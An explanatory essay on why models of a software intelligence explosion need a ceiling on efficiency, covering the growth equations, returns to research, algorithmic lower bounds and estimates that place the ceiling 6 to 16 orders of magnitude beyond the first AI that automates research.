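# Ceilings on software efficiency in models of an intelligence explosion

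## Why a model of an intelligence explosion needs a ceiling

An intelligence explosion is a period of accelerating progress in artificial intelligence that would begin once AI systems can design better AI systems. The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines, and could build one better than itself. Economists and AI forecasters have since expressed this process as equations. Under many plausible settings, AI capability in these equations becomes infinite within months or years. Hardly anyone takes that result literally, but nothing in the equations prevents it, so the modeller has to add an upper limit, called a ceiling.

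### The loop and its units

*Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes the classic scenario as a feedback loop in software. Better AI supplies more research labour, which finds better software, meaning algorithms, training data, training methods and the tools wrapped around a model. Better software then makes better AI on the same chips, and the loop repeats. This loop could run quickly because it doesn't require building new factories.

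Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the AI runs twice as efficiently, so the same chips can run two researchers. What happens next depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, two researchers need three months for the 6 papers, four researchers need four and a half months for the 18, and progress slows. If the second doubling instead takes only 3 papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the last, the second doubling takes a month and a half and every later one takes three quarters as long as the one before. The series 2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … adds up to 8 months, at which point the model has infinitely many researchers running on the same chips. Ideas get harder to find in both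 cases, and the threshold between them is where each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last.

Software efficiency, the quantity that doubles here, is how much AI capability a fixed amount of computation yields. If training a model took 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, a computer's elementary arithmetic steps) last year, and training an equally capable one takes 10^24 this year, software efficiency has risen tenfold. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by software efficiency, so a company with twice the chips and three times the efficiency has six times the effective compute. Forecasters count such gains in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, so a thousandfold gain is 3 OOMs.

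### One exponent, three kinds of growth

The simplest law that modellers use for the loop appears in Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*:

dA/dt = k A^q

A is a measure of the AI's capability, such as its software efficiency. The left-hand side is the speed at which A rises, k sets the overall pace, and the exponent q sets how strongly the current level of A contributes to further improvement. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, k A^(q−1), and the three regimes follow from it.

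These examples use k = 1 per year and start at A = 1. If q is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. With q = 1/2, it falls from 100% a year to about 17% a year over a decade, and A reaches 36. If q equals 1, the growth rate stays constant, so A grows exponentially and reaches about 22,000 in the same ten years. If q is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, and A becomes infinite in a finite time. With q = 2, A reaches 10 after 0.9 years, 1,000 after 0.999 years, and infinity after one year. For any q above 1 and a start at A = 1, A becomes infinite after 1/(k(q − 1)) years.

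An early example comes from Ray Solomonoff, who attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that launched AI as a field. As Ord retells it, computers double in speed every two years, and then AI researchers running on those computers take over making them faster. Their first doubling takes two years, but they then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This is the basic law with q = 2.

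*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) assumes that the cost of computing halves every four years, and that the halving time drops to two years once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. The model reaches infinity at a date that depends on spending. If each year's budget could buy, at the starting price, a machine workforce equal to the whole human field, infinity comes after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it comes after 11.11 years, and with a hundredth after 21.51. Solomonoff did not believe any of these dates, because infinities of this kind usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid. Since "infinity is a bit high", he settled for growth by a factor of at least 100 over the 11 years of the middle case.

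The prediction of infinite growth also comes partly from the choice of a power law, under which any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord points out that a slightly different equation, dA/dt = A log A, gives growth that is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date.

### Adding diminishing returns

The basic law leaves out the two things that usually slow research down: ideas get harder to find, and researchers get in each other's way. Economists have a standard law with both, the semi-endogenous growth model, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technology in general. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, apply it to AI software:

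dS/dt = a R^λ S^(1−β)

S is the level of software, R is the research input at a given moment, and a is a constant. The exponent λ captures "stepping on toes", the waste from many people working in parallel. At λ = 0.6, doubling the research input speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.5. The exponent β, which is above zero, captures how improvements get harder to find. At β = 0.25, a sixteenfold rise in S halves the growth rate that the same research input produces.

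With a fixed number of human researchers, R stays put and the growth rate can only fall. With a workforce that grows exponentially, growth settles at a steady rate, and economists mostly use the model that way. Automation changes R itself. In Davidson and Houlden's version, research input combines cognitive labour, with exponent α, and computation for experiments, with exponent 1 − α. The amount of computation stays constant. The labour now comes from AI, so it rises in proportion to S. Substituting this into the law gives

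dS/dt ∝ S^(1 + λα − β)

which is the basic law again, with q = 1 + λα − β. Diminishing returns have not removed the possibility of infinity. They have only set a condition for it: λα must exceed β.

Davidson and Houlden express that condition in terms of the returns to software research, r = λα/β. This is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, which researchers can at least try to measure. Since q = 1 + β(r − 1), the exponent q is above 1 exactly when r is, but the two can otherwise differ widely. Davidson and Houlden's median values are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and r = 1.2, which imply β = 0.25 and q = 1.05. Ord uses the letter r for the exponent q, which can cause confusion. An r of 1.2 makes each doubling about 13% shorter than the last in his equation, but about 3% shorter in Davidson and Houlden's model with their median values.

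It is uncertain whether r exceeds 1. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r and put the chance that progress accelerates at roughly 60%. Software could still improve a lot if r is below 1. In an example from Eth and Davidson, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

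### What the equations leave out

With Davidson and Houlden's median estimates and no ceiling, the law implies that software becomes infinitely good about 11 months after full automation. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months, where a doubling means that the same chips can run twice as many copies of the AI, or that the AI's capability has improved by an equally useful amount. They also assume that full automation initially makes progress eight times faster, so the first doubling takes about 11 days. The first millionfold gain takes five and a half months, the next not quite three, and the one after that about six weeks.

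Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects software progress to become infinite. Davidson and Houlden point out that no software will ever make a pocket calculator perform as well as a top human expert. There must be a limit to how well software can use a given set of chips, and Eth and Davidson note that r, the returns to software research, has to fall to zero at that limit because further research wouldn't help. Ord compares the situation to exponential growth in nature, which often turns out to be the lower half of an S-curve. An equation that goes to infinity can still accurately describe many orders of magnitude of progress before it fails.

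Diminishing returns don't impose a ceiling in the semi-endogenous law, because they have the same strength at every scale. Each doubling of S makes further progress harder by the same factor, whether S is near its starting point or a trillion times higher. Even with r below 1, S keeps rising forever, though more and more slowly. Leaving out a ceiling does little harm in that case, because S takes so long to reach absurd values. But if r is above 1, we can't use the model to predict how large the explosion will be without adding a limit, whether from the hardware, the current kind of algorithm or the available data.

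The answer then depends heavily on the limit supplied. If the median curve above stops abruptly at 6, 12 or 18 OOMs, it reaches that limit after roughly 5.5, 8.2 or 9.6 months, respectively. Between the lowest and highest limits, the dates differ by about four months and the final levels of software by a factor of a trillion. An abrupt limit leaves the path below it unchanged. With Davidson and Houlden's ceiling, however, r shrinks with every doubling on the way up, so a lower ceiling also slows progress from the start.

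### Distances quoted in years

Modellers often give the distance to the ceiling in "years of progress". Davidson and Houlden, for instance, equate 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (OOMs) with 6 to 16 years, because the effective compute used to train AI has recently risen about tenfold a year. These are years at the recent pace, and an explosion would cover the same distance in less time. That pace also includes progress from a source other than software. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of the OOMs gained each year to software, which amounts to roughly a threefold annual gain in efficiency.

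More recent estimates for software, collected in a review by the research organisation Epoch AI, are higher. Epoch's own estimate, by Ho and colleagues in December 2025, is a gain of 6× a year. Aaron Scher's 2025 estimate for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, has a median of 16× across his measurements and an overall guess of 20×. The review's own estimate is about 10× when all kinds of training are counted. The last column of the table shows how long software progress alone would take to cover 10 OOMs at each rate.

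| Estimate | Gain in software efficiency per year | Range | Years to cover 10 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 2× to 50× | 13 (6 to 33) |
| Scher, overall guess | 20× | 2× to 200× | 8 (4 to 33) |
| Author of the Epoch AI review | 10× | 2× to 50× | 10 (6 to 33) |

The ranges are wide because the data are poor. Companies seldom disclose how much computation they used to train a model, and benchmarks become too easy too quickly to support a long trend. Some of the estimates use only a handful of models. If software alone brings a 10× gain each year, overall progress, which includes growing hardware, exceeds one OOM a year, so less than ten years of such progress would reach a ceiling 10 OOMs away.

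The historical rate of software progress may also overstate how fast software could improve without more chips. Epoch AI discusses experiments in which the gain from replacing an older type of neural network, the LSTM, with a modern Transformer grew with the size of the training run, from 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP to 26× at 3 × 10^16. If much of past software progress was of this kind, it depended on ever larger training runs, and a loop confined to a fixed stock of chips would progress more slowly. But the experiments were small, and applying their results to frontier models means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Better training data may also account for much of the measured progress, and its benefits need not depend on scale in the same way.

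## Deciding which limit is meant

A ceiling 10 orders of magnitude (OOMs) away is hard to interpret unless the modeller specifies which quantity can grow by that much. The variable S in the growth equations stands for "the level of software", which could mean at least four things: how efficiently developers can train an AI, how efficiently they can run it, how many workers it is equivalent to, or how capable it is. Each may have its own limit, and a gain of one OOM in one seldom corresponds to a gain of exactly one OOM in another.

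### Four quantities called software

Training efficiency concerns how little computation it takes to produce a model of a given ability, and running efficiency concerns how little that model then needs for each task. Eth and Davidson cite OpenAI's findings that the computation needed to run a leading image-recognition system at a constant level of performance fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, and that the computation needed to train one fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Both efficiencies doubled about every 15 or 16 months. The two estimates differ more for language models. Training efficiency doubled roughly every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, while the amount of text that a dollar buys has doubled every 3.6 months since late 2021. Cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins explain part of the faster growth in text per dollar, so Eth and Davidson settle on a doubling time of six months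 for both efficiencies.

Training efficiency and running efficiency needn't rise together all the way to a ceiling. The computation for a training run grows with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the amount of training text, and a standard recipe, Chinchilla scaling, increases both in proportion. A model with ten times as many parameters therefore takes about a hundred times as much computation to train, but only about ten times as much to run per word. If better software cuts the computation needed to train a model with a given ability by a factor of 100, and developers keep to the recipe, the new model is a tenth of the size. The same chips can then run ten times as many copies, so a gain of two OOMs in training efficiency produces a gain of one OOM in running efficiency. This ratio isn't fixed, because developers can also improve running efficiency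 alone, for example by storing the parameters with fewer digits.

Davidson and Houlden in effect measure software in units of workers, since AI labour in their equations rises in proportion to S. Ord says that models of this type describe a "labour explosion", because they track how much work AI can do and not how intelligent it is. He regards them as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

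Estimates of how much labour a gain in effective compute provides are largely guesswork. Davidson and Houlden quote an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold gain might bring 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. Copies and speed account for a factor of 4,000, or 3.6 of the 6 OOMs. For labour to rise a millionfold too, the greater capability of each copy must supply the remaining factor of 250. The conversion affects the ceiling because Davidson and Houlden estimate the room for improvement mainly in training efficiency and then apply it to S, which their equations count in workers. If a hundredfold gain in training efficiency provided only ten times the labour, a ceiling 12 OOMs up in training efficiency would be only 6 OOMs up in S, the variable that drives the feedback loop.

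People usually care about capability, but it has no natural unit, so "ten times as capable" has no meaning until somebody picks a scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds that one player beats another, and the programs have improved exponentially on that measure. Modellers avoid this problem by using effective compute, which rates a system by the computation that older software would have needed to match it.

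### Upward and downward limits

One way to make that comparison is to hold capability fixed and look for the least computation that achieves it, which gives the limit downwards. The other is to hold computation fixed and look for the most capability it can yield, which gives the limit upwards. The distances to the two limits are equal if an improvement reduces the computation needed by the same factor at every scale, but otherwise they can differ.

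Suppose that capability is zero at 10^20 FLOP and rises by 1 point for each tenfold increase in training computation. A new algorithm increases the slope to 1.5 points per tenfold increase. At 10^26 FLOP, the old algorithm scores 6 and the new one scores 9. The new algorithm needs only 10^24 FLOP to score 6, so its gain measured downwards is 2 OOMs. The old algorithm would need 10^29 FLOP to score 9, so the new algorithm's gain measured upwards is 3 OOMs.

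*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) describes such gains with a function f(C), where the new algorithm needs only C/f(C) computation to match what the old one achieves with C. In the example, f(10^26) is 100 and f(10^29) is 1,000. The downward gain is the value of f at the amount of computation developers have. The upward gain is its value at the amount they would have needed with the old algorithm to match the new one's result, which may be far more than any training run has used.

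Some methods reduce the computation needed to match an existing model but don't make a better model possible with the same computation. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training computation, not counting the computation used to train BERT. Epoch AI points out that if the largest model so far took 10^25 FLOP, distillation can produce its equal with less but can't produce a better model with 10^25 FLOP. Other improvements add abilities that are hard to express as savings in computation. Eth and Davidson give the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by modifying GPT-3.5 to hold an informative conversation, and ask how to measure that progress.

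An intelligence explosion could depend on both limits. Running more copies of an AI of a given ability depends on the downward limit for the computation used to run it, and building a smarter AI on the same chips depends on the upward limit for training. Estimates of the distance to these limits usually start from the human brain, which performs about 10^24 FLOP by adulthood. This comparison suggests how little computation human-level ability could require. It doesn't establish how much ability a training run of 10^28 FLOP could yield, unless efficiency gains at the human level also apply at levels no brain has reached.

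### Six places where progress could stop

Ord lists six ceilings at which improvement in an AI's intelligence or efficiency may slow to nothing. The last column of the table adds what each ceiling implies if the chips stay the same.

| Ceiling | Why progress would stop there | Could new software pass it on the same chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner must run experiments, can lose unbalanced games and can't predict some chaotic systems | No |
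| Intelligence per unit of resource | Even the best algorithms and hardware have only one star's resources to work with for a long time | No |
| Hardware paradigm | The best silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows | No, and the existing chips are a tighter limit |
| Algorithmic paradigm | The best neural network may fall far short of the best use of the same computation | Yes, with a different kind of algorithm |
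| Training data | The available data lack information on many subjects, especially things people don't put into words | Partly, if AI can collect or generate what is missing |
| Earlier limits | Limitations of the starting AI stall the ascent | That depends on the limitation |

Davidson and Houlden's ceiling comes closest to intelligence per unit of resource, where the resource is only the chips a company already has. They acknowledge that their model leaves out the possibilities that the current paradigm stops yielding progress soon after AI research becomes fully automatic and that AI discovers a radically better one. If neural networks have a low ceiling of their own, progress could stop many orders of magnitude short of the best possible software, even if the estimated distance to it is correct.

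Ord observes that discussions of an intelligence explosion sometimes assume, without saying so, that it would end only at the limits of intelligence itself, and so describe the resulting AI as omniscient or perfectly rational. The explosion might instead level off significantly below those limits. Systems could become so large and complex that further improvements break as much as they fix, which would stop progress before any system reached an optimum. In that case the stopping point would depend on where the process began, and two companies that started with different algorithms or data could end up with AIs of very different ability. Ord also considers limits on the speed of growth, such as a minimum time for each round of improvement, but these don't cap the level AI eventually reaches.

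Capability may also be limited even if efficiency is not. Ord argues that even unlimited effective compute wouldn't necessarily make an AI better than humans at everything. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics or programming, and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. On tasks whose answers can't be checked reliably, more practice may not help, and performance may plateau. This argument applies to current architectures and training methods. An AI that had mastered every checkable task might invent a way to train on the rest, but that would be a software advance rather than the result of more computation alone.

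Some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. A system that fails at 1% of its tasks completes about 100 tasks per failure, and one that fails at 0.1% completes about 1,000. For a system that never fails, the number of tasks per failure is infinite, but the success rate is only 100%. Ord thinks a popular measure of AI progress, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by the evaluation organisation METR, behaves somewhat like this. An infinite result would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the AI could still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

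### What mathematics guarantees

Fixed hardware certainly has some ceiling. Eth and Davidson argue in a footnote that a fixed stock of hardware can run only finitely many distinct algorithms. If every possible program were scored on a test with a time limit, one score would therefore be the highest. But the number of programs is enormous. A chip with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold 2^(640 billion) different contents, a number with about 190 billion digits. The argument doesn't show whether the best program is twice as good as today's software or a trillion times as good, and Eth and Davidson allow that other limits may be much lower.

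For some tasks, computer scientists can prove the minimum work any method must do. *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (Liu, 2021) gives the standard proof for sorting a list by comparing pairs of items. A list of n items can arrive in n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 different orders. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. A method that always works therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, which grows in proportion to n log n. For 1,000 items, the minimum is 8,530. Mergesort, which splits the list, sorts the parts and merges them, never needs more than 8,977, so no comparison method can improve on its worst case by more than about 5%.

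That bound covers only methods that compare items. Counting sort, which works for whole numbers from a limited range, tallies how often each value occurs. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, estimate that it takes about 4n steps, or 4,000 for the same list. So a proven ceiling on one type of method needn't apply to another type, and a ceiling on neural networks wouldn't have to be a ceiling on AI as a whole.

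Nobody knows the minimum number of steps needed for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in neural networks. The schoolbook method multiplies two n × n tables of numbers in about n³ steps. Any method needs at least about n², since it has to read every entry. In theory, the best known algorithms take fewer than n^2.4 steps, but Sherry and Thompson know of no implementations, because the constant factors that this notation omits are huge. For n = 10,000, the schoolbook method takes about 10^12 steps and the lower bound is about 10^8. Nobody has proved whether practical software can close this gap of 4 OOMs. Training a competent AI researcher is a much vaguer task, with no exact specification from which to derive a useful bound.

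Prediction has a floor of a different kind. Developers score a language model by its loss, which is lower the more probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. Scaling laws describe how the loss falls with training computation C:

loss = E + a C^(−b)

The constant E is the irreducible loss, which exists because text is partly unpredictable. After "She was born in", for example, even a perfect model can't always predict which city follows. Gundlach and colleagues put E at 1.9 for their data, which is about as much uncertainty as a choice among seven equally likely word fragments. With the exponent b of 0.093 that they measured for a Transformer, halving the gap between the loss and E takes about 1,700 times as much computation. The randomness of text implies that some floor exists, but the value of E is an estimate from a fitted curve and changes with the data. E also limits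 only how well a model can predict text. A better algorithm could still reach any loss above the floor with far less computation, and nobody knows how good at research a perfect predictor of text would be.

Landauer's limit, which sometimes comes up in these discussions, is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. It allows at most about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) treats it as a limit on chips. At roughly ten erasures per operation, chips could perform 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, about 6.5 OOMs more than today's, and reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might go further. But the limit doesn't affect how many operations a task requires. Sorting 1,000 items by comparison takes at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case, however much energy each one uses. In a software intelligence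 explosion the chips stay as they are, so a modeller can't use Landauer's limit to locate the software ceiling.

### How often ordinary algorithms reached their limit

The history of textbook algorithms gives some idea of how common ceilings are. Sherry and Thompson reviewed 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and grouped the algorithms into 113 families, one for each problem. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement if its worst-case running time grew more slowly with the size of the problem, for instance as n log n instead of n². On average, a family had 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even for large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average because a better algorithm had replaced one whose running time grew exponentially. For problems with a million items, the median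 family improved by 15% a year, and 30% of families improved faster than hardware did.

Progress has slowed since the 1970s. By Liu's count, 33% of the existing families improved in that decade and 7% in the 2010s. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms may already have been optimal, the remaining ideas may have been harder to find, or researchers may have turned to approximate methods. To see how many were optimal, Liu collected the best lower bound for each of the 113 problems. For 64% of them, the best algorithm already matches the bound, and for another 15% it comes close. Only 4 problems still have room for an exponential gain. Some of the bounds depend on unproved conjectures that most computer scientists believe.

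An algorithm can also reach its limit decades before anyone knows it has. In 1968, Taras Vintsyuk found a method that takes about n² steps to count the edits needed to turn one string of n letters into another. In 2015, two teams showed that this is essentially the best possible, assuming one of those conjectures. Until then, researchers who failed to beat the method couldn't tell whether they had reached a ceiling or were missing an idea. AI researchers who run out of improvements may be in the same position.

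Liu's 64% doesn't show that AI software is probably near its limit, because it covers exact algorithms for precisely stated problems, and AI training is neither exact nor precisely stated. "Optimal" here also ignores constant factors. An algorithm that takes 100n steps counts as optimal if the lower bound grows like n, even if another algorithm could do the job in n steps, which would be a gain of 2 OOMs for an AI developer. Eth and Davidson use Sherry and Thompson's data as a rough guide to how fast software might improve if a very different type of AI replaced the current one. The guide is very rough, since the algorithm families range from no progress to doublings in under a year. The data do show that large improvements were infrequent, which suggests that a smooth approach to a ceiling is a modelling convenience rather than a description of how algorithms improve.

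### Gains that depend on scale

The benefit of a better algorithm often grows with the size of the problem. For nearest-neighbour search, which finds the closest match to an item in a collection, Sherry and Thompson calculate a 15-fold improvement for 100 items and a roughly 4-million-fold improvement for 100 million items. Gundlach and colleagues, including Thompson, found a similar pattern in language models.

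Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain an earlier estimate that training efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They altered one component of a small Transformer at a time and measured how much more or less computation it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the innovations improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested made the modern Transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of network, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Improvements evidently overlap, so a modeller who adds up the orders of magnitude from a list of possible innovations may set the ceiling too high. Even including published estimates for better data and other changes they hadn't tested, the total gain at small scale was less than 100-fold.

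Larger training runs account for most of the rest. The experiments that Epoch AI discusses, in which the Transformer's lead over the LSTM widened with scale, come from this study. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated that lead to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers improves efficiency by 352×. Chinchilla scaling, which replaced a recipe that used too much of the computation on larger models and too little on data, adds a factor of 3.7×, and everything else adds 2.6×. The total is about 3,360×, and the two innovations whose benefits depend on scale account for 88% of it, measured in orders of magnitude. The total rests on a long extrapolation and is sensitive to how the LSTM scales, which researchers have studied much less than the scaling of Transformers.

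If this is right, even the rate of progress depends on the algorithm used as the baseline. Mixture-of-experts models use only part of the network on each word. In a series of ever larger ones, the efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but the advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at 2×, which amounts to no progress. Similarly, a claim that the ceiling is "10 OOMs" away could be true relative to one algorithm at one scale and false relative to another, so a modeller has to specify both.

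With hardware fixed, the gains from innovations already in use stop growing, so further progress has to come from new ones, which may also be harder to find. An algorithm that helps only at large scale can look mediocre or even harmful in a small trial, and researchers with a fixed stock of chips can run few large trials.

The stock of chips would be fixed but large. A company that had just automated AI research would presumably own enormous clusters, so if its AI found an architecture that improved on the Transformer as much as the Transformer improved on the LSTM, the company would immediately get the benefits of using it at large scale. Better data probably explains more of the latest progress than scale does, since Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the year before its review without much growth in training computation. But Ord's list also includes a ceiling on data.

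## Estimating the distance in orders of magnitude

Davidson and Houlden give the most detailed public estimate of the ceiling, placing it 6 to 16 OOMs above the software that first automates AI research. They estimate how much more efficiently a person learns than such an AI would, then add their estimate of how far human learning falls short of the best possible learning. The human brain is the natural reference point because no other known system learns to do research, and scientists can at least roughly estimate how much computation it performs.

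The total is an upper limit. If software improved by 16 orders of magnitude, a training run of 10^28 FLOP would produce an AI that would take 10^44 FLOP to match with the older software.

### The computation in a human lifetime

The usual figure for the brain comes from Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does. According to Open Philanthropy, which published the report, he used four methods of estimation and consulted more than 30 experts. Davidson and Houlden multiply Carlsmith's figure by the roughly 10^9 seconds in thirty years to get 10^24 FLOP for everything a person learns up to adulthood.

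This number is a rough estimate. Carlsmith's estimates from the brain's known mechanisms, such as the number of synapses and how often they pass on signals, range from about 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. A lifetime of learning could therefore take anywhere from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. Carlsmith also asked how much computation would be enough to match the brain, so the minimum needed could be lower. If 10^13 FLOP per second is enough, human learning is a hundred times more efficient than the usual figure suggests, and AI has further to go to catch up.

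### The gap between automated research and human learning

Forethought, the research organisation behind these papers, uses the name ASARA for AI that can fully automate AI research. Davidson and Houlden define it as AI that can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. In what they call "a very toy calculation", they assume that training ASARA takes 10^28 FLOP, a tenth of what Epoch AI thinks the largest company could manage by the end of the decade. That is 4 OOMs more than the compute in a human lifetime.

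Their calculation also assumes that a trained ASARA does as much useful research per FLOP as a human expert's brain. They check this against their definition by supposing that the company has chips that perform 10^21 FLOP per second, enough to complete the training run in about four months. The same chips could then run a million ASARA workers at 10^15 FLOP per second each. If the company had 1,000 human researchers, it would have 1,000 AI workers per researcher, close to the 30 × 30 = 900 in the definition.

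The range of 2 to 6 OOMs around the estimate of 4 is meant to allow for uncertainty about both the brain and ASARA, but uncertainty about the brain alone is enough to fill it. With 10^28 FLOP for ASARA, the gap is 6 OOMs if a human lifetime uses 10^22 FLOP and 2 OOMs if it uses 10^26. The range therefore leaves no allowance for error in the ASARA figure.

Companies rarely publish how much computation they use in training, so outsiders can't say how close the leading models of 2026 are to the 10^28 FLOP that Davidson and Houlden assume for ASARA, or how much more computation a system would need before it could automate research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) quotes Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which is about 20 times the computation of a human lifetime and about a 500th of Davidson and Houlden's figure. Frontier training runs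 have grown by around 4.5× a year since 2010. If that pace had continued from August 2022, when GPT-4 had reportedly finished training, the largest runs would have reached 10^28 FLOP in about September 2026. However, the 90% interval for growth between 2022 and 2024 is 1.5× to 11.8× a year, and four years at those rates lead to anything from 10^26 to 4 × 10^29 FLOP.

The distance to the ceiling is measured from ASARA's starting efficiency, so a more wasteful ASARA has a more distant ceiling. If the first system to automate research needed only 10^26 FLOP, the gap to human learning would shrink to 2 OOMs, because ASARA would start closer to the same best possible software. The distance also depends on the starting date. Davidson and Houlden have a version of their model that begins before ASARA exists, and for it they add 3 OOMs for the software progress still to come, which puts the ceiling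 9 to 19 OOMs away.

The gap also depends on whether a company could match the brain's efficiency on the chips it already has. Evolution developed the brain's hardware and software together, while a software intelligence explosion has to use existing chips, which have limits on memory access that neurons don't. Even the brain's exact learning algorithm might run inefficiently on those chips.

### Whether evolution should count

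A newborn's brain has a structure and a way of learning that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and one could argue that this evolution was part of its training. Ajeya Cotra estimated the computation involved in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a 2020 draft report that uses the computation needed to train transformative AI to predict when it will arrive. According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 of our ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm, which gives a total of about 10^41 FLOP since the first neurons. By that count, an ASARA that takes 10^28 FLOP to train would be 13 OOMs more efficient than humans, and the brain would not be evidence of a gap.

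But it seems wrong to count evolution when estimating the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden point out that the human genome can't hold more than about 10^9 bits, which is one bit for every 100,000 synapses. Evolution passed on a learning algorithm and some predispositions, since the genome is too small to carry finished knowledge the way a copy of a trained model does. The counterpart in AI is the research that led to the Transformer, and nobody includes that in the computation of a training run. Besides, the ceiling depends on how good software can be, regardless of how hard it is to discover.

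Whether AI could reach the brain's efficiency with a fixed stock of chips depends partly on how much compute it takes to discover how. At 10^21 FLOP per second, repeating evolution's 10^41 FLOP would take about 3 trillion years. Another of Cotra's scenarios assumes a far more efficient, gradient-guided search for a model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes. Its median estimate is about 10^33 FLOP, which would still take the same chips about 30,000 years. Neither number is a forecast, since Cotra's estimate is for 2020 algorithms and researchers who understand why a method works can skip most of the search. Even so, the brain shows that very efficient learning is possible but gives little evidence of how quickly an AI could work out how to do it.

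### Seven ways to learn better than a person

To estimate how far software could exceed the efficiency of human learning, Davidson and Houlden list seven possible improvements and give a range for each. The last row of the table gives the product of the factors.

| Improvement on human learning | Factor | OOMs | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data for the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 | 1 to 5 | The brain has about 10^14 synapses but only 10^9 seconds in which to learn |
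| More relevant data | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 | Even an AI expert spends at most 8 hours a day on focused, relevant learning |
| Better data | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 | Excellent teaching speeds up learning, and AI could supply examples of superhuman work |
| Fewer physical constraints | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2 | Signals in the brain travel slowly, and a synapse can respond only to what happens near it |
| The best of human variation | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 | People differ greatly in ability, and software could combine their advantages |
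| Better learning rules | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Evolution searches blindly, and the genome limits how complicated the rules can be |
| Better coordination | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 | Copies of an AI could share their internal states instead of using language |
| All seven | 7,000 to 9 × 10^13 | 4 to 14 | |

A few of these ranges come from calculations. A person who spends 8 hours a day on relevant learning wastes two thirds of the brain's computation, which gives the factor of 3. The factor of 10 corresponds to 2.4 hours a day. For human variation, doubling the computation in lifetime learning is roughly estimated to add about 30 IQ points, so an extra 100 points would take 3.3 doublings, or a factor of 10. The figure for more data comes from a scaling law. Most of the other ranges are guesses, and Davidson and Houlden put "maybe" in front of several of them.

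Not everything on the list is a gain in learning efficiency. Better coordination would make a large team of AIs more productive, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce the computation needed for training. Ordinary AI also has some of the advantages already. Current models can reuse the same weights in different parts of the network, which neurons can't do, and gradient descent adjusts the whole network at once. Developers also give a model far more data for its size than a brain gets. Yet on these assumptions, ASARA would still learn 10,000 times less efficiently than a person. To reach the estimated ceiling, new software would have to combine these advantages with whatever makes the brain so efficient, and it's unclear whether the two are compatible.

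The seven ranges multiply to between 4 and 14 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden find the high end extreme and suspect that some gains appear under more than one heading, so they lower it to 10. Adding the gap of 2 to 6 OOMs between ASARA and human learning gives the final range of 6 to 16. An earlier version of their paper gave the high end as 12 OOMs before the reduction. When a reader pointed out that the factors multiply to 14, Davidson corrected that figure but kept the 10, since it was a judgement about what seems plausible rather than the result of a formula.

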